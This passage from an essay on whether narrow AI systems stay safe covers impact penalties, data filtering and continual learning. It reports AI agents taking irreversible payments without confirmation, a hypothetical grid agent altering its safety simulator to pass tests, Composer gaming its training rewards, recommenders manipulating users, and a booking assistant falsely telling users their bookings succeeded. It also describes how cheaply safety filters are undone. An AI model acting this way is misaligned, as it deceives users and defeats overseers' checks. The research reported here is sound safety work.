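The extra goals don't have to be well chosen. Five randomly generated goals were enough in Turner and colleagues' small simulated worlds, although an agent using the basic version of the method still disabled its off-switch.

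Neither method requires anyone to specify which effects are bad, but both need a lot of information about what actions do. Krakovna and colleagues' exact measure uses the reachability of every state from every other, plus a simulator that predicts what would happen if the agent did nothing. They consider this unworkable in anything more complex than a gridworld. Turner and colleagues' agents learned the values of their extra goals over 6,000 practice episodes, and acted at random for the first 4,000. A robot arm that practised this way in a real room would break many objects while it learned.

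Saisubramanian and colleagues note that such methods assume the agent represents the world well enough to calculate the penalty, which the Go program doesn't. For systems with limited representations, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein propose that people change the surroundings instead. For example, the owner could move the lamp if they foresee the problem.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) argues against limiting a system's ability to predict, because the system needs that ability to avoid side effects. But almost any movement can eventually change the weather, so a strict penalty on side effects may stop a system that predicts such changes from acting at all. The system has to distinguish a slightly different breeze from a hurricane, which requires some information about which effects people mind. Doing nothing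 isn't always a safe baseline either, since a self-driving car that does nothing on a motorway will probably crash.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a newer method that builds on attainable utility preservation. The method accepts any scoring function in place of the Q-values and adjusts λ during use, with a formal guarantee on the rate of violations.

### Payments without permission

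Language models usually have some information about the effects of their tools, but they don't always act on it. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) labelled each tool in a simulated office by its effect. They labelled a tool "destructive" if nobody can undo its effect, as with tools that delete data, contact people or move money. The models didn't see the labels, but their instructions told them to get confirmation before doing anything irreversible. A model with 4 billion parameters made 94 destructive calls without confirmation in 498 tasks.

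Training on good examples raised the model's success in the office from 53% to 99% and eliminated these violations. The researchers then tested it in an online shop with tools it had not seen in training. Two trained versions completed 79% and 83% of the tasks, up from 74% for the original model. But unconfirmed payments, cancellations and refunds rose from 7 in 547 tasks to 37 and 24 respectively.

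The original model usually asked before spending money. Training made the models better at using unfamiliar tools but less careful with them. Kovalenko and Redchych think the trained models linked asking for confirmation to the names of the office tools. In another version, they put the effect labels into the tools' descriptions and varied the tools' names during training. Violations fell only from 24 to 19, which could be due to chance.

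A system can also understand an action but lack one crucial fact. For example, an agent may know that ordering twice costs twice as much, but not know whether the first order went through. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a 2026 study by Li of cases in which an agent's request was still being processed or had arrived twice. Leading agents repeated the action in 56% to 74% of these cases. Giving each request a unique key lets the receiving system ignore duplicates even if the agent remains uncertain. In Li's study, this reduced one repetition rate from 28% to 4%.

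### Broad knowledge as a safeguard

Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that a system with a narrow task can have broad knowledge. His example is an ideal machine translator, which would need information about sport, chemistry, history and human motives, but whose task would still be to take in one piece of text and return another. He expects broad knowledge to be useful, and not dangerous in itself, in tasks ranging from driving cars to designing a city's transport system. He leaves open how many other tasks are like this.

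Translation is a favourable example because a translator only outputs text, so action confinement provides part of the safety. Drexler also argues that a system could learn to predict what people approve and disapprove of from the huge record in news, fiction, law and history, and check its plans against those predictions. This argument applies better to a system with an email account, and such predictions would help the impact measures tell important effects from trivial ones.

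But a system can check only the effects it predicts. Drexler acknowledges that a model of human approval may miss unpredictable, unintended consequences, even if it works well on intended ones. He also accepts that the same broad understanding could create enormous risks if autonomous corporations used it to maximise profit without constraints.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) develops the second concern mathematically. Its example is a coding agent that manages the software for an electricity grid, with the objective of reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. An agent that acted at random would struggle to get even one code change accepted, but a highly capable agent loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that its code still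 passes, which risks a catastrophic blackout.

Marklund and colleagues' main theorem concerns an agent that knows its environment and fully maximises a fixed objective based only on outcomes. To avoid catastrophe, the objective must contain at least D/p bits of information about what its designer wants. p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome, and D is larger when fewer outcomes are acceptable. If D is 4 bits and p is one in a million, the minimum is 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which a designer could easily supply. The researchers expect real tasks to need far more, because describing one outcome might take terabytes and a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. A second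 version allows groups of outcomes to share a value, but they argue that this is unlikely to solve the problem.

This work gives premise 4 its strongest theoretical support, since random or simple behaviour is safe under its conditions. But its definition of catastrophe guarantees part of that result. The threshold for catastrophe is never higher than the average result of the best policy that contains no information about the environment or the designer's wishes, so that policy can't count as catastrophic on average, however much damage it does. The examples also involve actuators that take skill to use. A humanoid robot with an untrained controller falls over, for instance, whereas Power Peg took no skill to use because a single flag activated it.

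Marklund and colleagues prove that an agent with a very imperfect objective can do better than an uninformed policy if something limits how hard it optimises, so they don't recommend complete ignorance either. Developers already limit optimisation by stopping training early or keeping a policy close to an earlier one, and both methods can also limit how much the agent learns about its environment. The proof shows that a suitable objective and limit exist, but it doesn't give developers a way to find them.

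## Whether a narrow system stays narrow in use

A system's ignorance protects people only as long as the system stays ignorant. Premise 3, that the system's model doesn't grow, is true of the Go program on the day its owner connects the email account, but it may be false a year later if the program has been learning since.

### How new knowledge gets in

A deployed system's knowledge can widen in five ways:

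- Its weights can change in response to live experience.
- It can keep a lasting memory. An assistant might save a note that Ms Park prefers to play on Saturdays and read it weeks later, although its weights are the same.
- It can look things up in a database or on the internet (retrieval).
- Its actuators can return observations. An email account receives replies, and a command line prints the result of each command.
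- Its developer can retrain it on usage logs. Each version's weights stay frozen, but the next version learns from what happened to the last.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Continual Learning in Transition* that researchers used to equate continual learning with changing a model's weights in a dedicated training stage. Much of it now happens after deployment, through changes to memories, stored skills and rules of behaviour outside the network.

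AlphaZero's network takes only the state of the game as input, so it couldn't use replies to its emails. Its owner could add a text input and train it on every email it receives, about 15,000 words a day. The BabyLM challenge, a contest to train language models on little text, allows up to 100 million words, which is enough for a basic grasp of English. The Go program would take about 18 years to receive that many, while a language model can use the first reply immediately.

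A frozen model's memory can hold code, so a system can gain new abilities without any change to the model's weights. Voyager, a 2023 agent that played the video game Minecraft, used GPT-4 with frozen weights. It wrote small programs for tasks such as making tools, saved the ones that worked, and combined them into more complicated ones. Some people who trust narrow systems compare a frozen model's memory to the settings of an ordinary program, which only choose among things the program can already do. That comparison is fair when the memory holds only data such as a user's preferences.

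### Models kept ignorant on purpose

The clearest evidence on how long ignorance lasts comes from language models whose developers deliberately left something out. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For some of them, they first removed text related to biological weapons:

1. A language model listed key terms from 24,453 documents on dangerous biology.
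2. A simple program flagged every training document that contained two or more of these terms.
3. The strict filter removed everything flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in the final phase. A milder version had a classifier check the flagged documents in the final phase and put the harmless ones back.

The models' knowledge was hard to measure with a standard multiple-choice test, because always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with an expected 25% for guessing among four options. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no loss in unrelated abilities.

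O'Brien and colleagues then tested whether further training would give the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of text about dangerous biology, more than ten times as much training as models whose safeguards were added after pretraining could resist. Training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles gave the filtered models none of this knowledge, but it quickly undid the safeguards of models that had learned the biology and then been trained to suppress it. So a model that never learned about one subject can learn about others and remain ignorant of the first.

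Filtering removed facts from the models but left them able to use information supplied in their input. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the relevant summary was in their input. Circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's processing of a forbidden subject, stopped them from using the summaries. However, no model resisted a combination of further training and a summary in its input.

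O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a dangerous page is easy to find, a person could search for it without the model, so the model adds little. This is more reassuring about misuse by people than about an agent that runs its own searches, because then nobody has to look for the page. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also warns that retrieval limits what filtering can guarantee.

The models were small, answered test questions and had no tools, so the experiment doesn't show what they would do with an actuator. It does allow a rough comparison of the routes. The Go program's inbox would take about 40 years to receive 305 million tokens, while a summary takes up a few hundred tokens and works immediately.

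### How much it costs to undo a filter

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, hid individual words and phrases about medicine instead of deleting whole documents. They had reason to worry about fragments, because the early language model GPT-2 had picked up some French from phrases quoted in English documents. Their largest filtered model was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were deleted, the equivalent figure was about 1/30.

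The filtered models could still tell medical text from other text, and the ones whose medical words had been replaced with a blank learned to refuse medical questions about twice as readily as an unfiltered model. This partly answers the objection that a system can't be cautious about what it doesn't represent. A model may recognise that a subject is unfamiliar while knowing little else about it. The filtered models, for example, struggled to distinguish text on neurology from text on infectious disease.

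Protein models are closer to the Go program because they are narrow from the start. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein models with and without viral sequences and compared how much they improved as they grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. On predicting the effects of mutations in non-viral proteins, the filtered models gained 99% as much from growth as the unfiltered ones. On viral proteins they gained only 36% as much, with a margin of error from 13% to 60%. Greater skill with non-viral proteins therefore carried over only partly to viral ones.

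Restoring the missing skill took at most 20 hours on one specialised chip, or about $80, even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the long training runs in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $50. O'Brien and colleagues expect finding suitable text to be the main obstacle, since the biology dataset they used was part of a project that cost more than $200,000. An AI system whose work produces logs full of such text would have it at no extra cost.

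Developers can make a narrow model harder to broaden. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated normal training on filtered data with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. A one-billion-parameter model then needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text to catch up as it did after filtering alone.

Filtering works less well on tendencies than on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues note that models trained without toxic text are not reliably harder to turn toxic. They suggest that precise facts come from a small number of documents, whereas rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests does not depend on such facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds filtering more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Filtering might keep a system from learning how to culture a virus, but it probably would not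 keep it from learning that people respond to flattery.

### Writing facts into a model's weights

A person who reads a page usually remembers some of it the next day. Getting language models to do this without a separate memory has been difficult, though researchers have made progress since 2025.

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write notes on what followed from a passage and then train on them. Reinforcement learning rewarded notes that helped the updated model answer questions about the passage without seeing it. The model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any update and 33.5% after training on the passage itself. With its own notes it reached 39.7%, and 47.0% after reinforcement learning had improved them. As the model trained on more passages one after another, it gradually did worse on the earlier ones.

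O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured this forgetting with invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10°C. They trained a model on 20 such facts, one after another. When they taught each fact by repeating a single sentence, the model answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly by the end. When they used 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46% correctly. Retention depended on how they taught the later facts. Even when they taught the first fact with varied examples, the model forgot it if they taught each of the next ten by repeating a single sentence.

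A model may still store a fact that it can no longer use. In 54 cases, the model failed every question about a fact it had learned by repetition, but still assigned the original sentence a higher likelihood than before training, typically keeping 69% of the increase. Hou and colleagues describe a related effect, "spurious forgetting", in which a model gets worse at a task but keeps the underlying knowledge, so the skill is easy to recover. A developer therefore can't be sure that a model lacks a fact just because it answers questions about it wrongly.

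Newer methods try to control where and how often a model changes. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) trains a model to choose which of its weights to change for each new text, and rewards it for learning that text and for remembering earlier ones. *Nested Learning* (2025) gives a network several layers of memory that update at different speeds, and discusses how to convert an existing model into a continual learner. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026) reported that a model with 27 billion parameters had diagnosed its own failures and edited its weights in a single conversation, with no training procedure. It then did significantly better on problems it had never seen. But finding a better way to solve problems doesn't in itself teach a model anything about a new email account.

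Robots have a more direct route. *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (NYU CDS, 2026) describes a world model by Ying Wang and colleagues that responds, during planning, to mismatches between its predictions and what happens, such as when an object weighs less than expected. A planner of this kind could correct its predictions about a new arm while using it.

### What networks lose as they learn

A system can become narrower as it learns, because new training can make it forget what it knew. *Weight Factorization and Centralization for Continual Learning in Speech Recognition* (2025) reports that a speech recogniser adapted to mixed Arabic and English improved at that task but rapidly got worse in other languages, such as German.

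A model can sometimes learn a new domain while losing little of its existing ability. When Maiwald and colleagues taught a filtered protein model about viruses, they closed a gap of about 0.4 on their measure of prediction error. The model's error on other proteins rose by at most 0.026, so it ended up broader than before.

Forgetting can also remove safeguards. Hou and colleagues cite a benchmark in which training models on a series of new tasks eroded their safety training as well as their general ability. An assistant that has learned to ask before sending money could lose that habit while learning to file invoices, but still know how to send money.

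Networks can also lose the ability to learn new things, which is called loss of plasticity. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. Its accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th, about what a simple linear model achieves. They fixed this by continually resetting a few of the network's least useful units to random values. Clare Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that combining two common techniques, layer normalisation and weight decay, also prevents much of the loss.

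Stiffness of this kind is not a reliable way to keep a system ignorant. It appeared in fairly small networks trained from scratch, and known methods reduce it. A company can also train a new network on the old one's logs.

A narrow update can have broad effects without adding any knowledge. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers about 20% of the time on selected questions unrelated to code. It already contained the knowledge needed to write those answers, and the training changed which knowledge it used.

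### Products that learn from their users

Some industrial systems keep learning and stay narrow. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested continual learning on data from the engineering company Bosch, using models that predict maintenance needs across 25 product configurations over five years. Cost-related measures were more than 40% lower than with other approaches. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) reports a commercial product that lets factory vision software adapt to changes in production. Such a model can keep learning for decades without learning anything about email, because nothing in its data depends on emails.

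The coding company Cursor updates a much broader model in this way. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains its coding agent, Composer, on the reactions of live users. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights and tests the result. A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. In one comparison, the share of the agent's edits that users kept rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

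Composer also learned things that nobody meant to teach it. Cursor at first discarded any training example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool. Composer learned to make invalid requests when it was likely to fail at a task, because this avoided the penalty. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it was never penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor's engineers corrected both problems.

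Both tricks exploit the way Cursor processes its data, which Composer could learn about only through its effect on the rewards. Neither trick has anything to do with programming. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with, so that each attempt amounts to a bug report. This works for cheating that users or engineers notice, but a trick that pleases the user and harms someone else would produce no complaint.

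A system in use can go through a very large number of trials quickly. Cursor's earlier model Tab, which suggests code as the user types, learned from accepted and rejected suggestions and handled over 400 million requests a day, according to RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025). At that rate, it would take about three minutes to handle 850,000 requests, which is the number of periods the pricing programs needed. RLinf calls Tab the first successful case of a live service improved by online reinforcement learning, but recommender systems have been learning from live users for much longer.

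### Feeds that never stop learning

In 2022 ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, described a recommender system that passes newly learned parameters to the live service within minutes.

Russell's claim that such systems learn to change what people want depends on how far ahead they look. Suppose a user clicks on 50% of ordinary posts and 40% of alarming ones, but after seeing 20 alarming posts comes to click on 70% of them. Over 100 posts, ordinary ones earn 50 clicks on average, and alarming ones earn

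20 × 0.4 + 80 × 0.7 = 64

A system that maximises only the next click never shows the alarming posts, because they have a 40% chance of being clicked and the alternative has a 50% chance. Training the system to maximise clicks over the whole period rewards it for changing the user.

David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike showed in 2020 that an outer process selecting among learners can restore the long-term incentive that short-sighted training is meant to remove. A company that compares several short-sighted versions of its feed and keeps whichever has the most active users after three months may be running such a process without realising it.

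In 2022 Micah Carroll, Russell and two colleagues tested the claim on simulated users whose preferences depended on what they had seen. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement did shift these users' preferences in manipulative ways. The researchers could predict the shifts and penalise them, and the penalised recommenders still kept users engaged. But the researchers had programmed the simulated users' preferences to change, so the experiment shows what a recommender would learn if real people's preferences change in the same way.

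Evidence from real users is weaker. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feeds of thousands of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. After three months, these users had spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and level of polarisation had not measurably changed. This counts against large, quick effects but is weaker evidence against slow ones, since three months may be too short to undo the effects of years of algorithmic feeds. Critics also noted that Meta had emergency measures against misinformation in place for part of the study, so the algorithmic feed may have been milder than usual.

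A later experiment did change attitudes. In 2024 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of about 1,200 users of X for ten days. Increasing or decreasing users' exposure to hostile political content changed how warmly they felt about the opposing party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. So the order of a feed can influence people, at least slightly. No one has yet shown that a deployed system has learned to use that influence to make users more profitable, and outsiders can rarely inspect these systems.

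A feed algorithm that has run for ten years has learned more about its own domain, but it would still be useless with an email account. Premise 3 can therefore fail in a way that is easy to miss if we call the system "narrow", because a system can keep learning how to influence people through the one actuator it has always had.

### Assistants that learn to please

When developers train a language model on user feedback, they give a system with broad knowledge of people the same incentive as the feed algorithm. In 2024 Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small language models to earn approval from simulated users. One model, a booking assistant, received accurate results from its tool when bookings failed, but learned to tell users that the bookings had succeeded because users approved of successful bookings.

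A model also learned to recognise and manipulate the users who responded well to manipulation, even when only 2% of the simulated users did, while behaving normally with nearly everyone else. A developer who sampled a few conversations would probably miss this. If 2% of conversations are affected, a random sample of 30 has about a 55% chance of containing none. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity didn't reliably reveal the problem either. Mixing in safety training, or using another model to remove manipulative examples, sometimes helped and sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

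These users were also simulated, but something similar soon happened to real users. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas, and began to withdraw it within days. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that limited flattery. It also said the model's memory of a user could make the flattery worse in some cases.

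Later that year, Batu El and James Zou trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In their sales experiment, a 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, although the models were instructed to stick to the facts.
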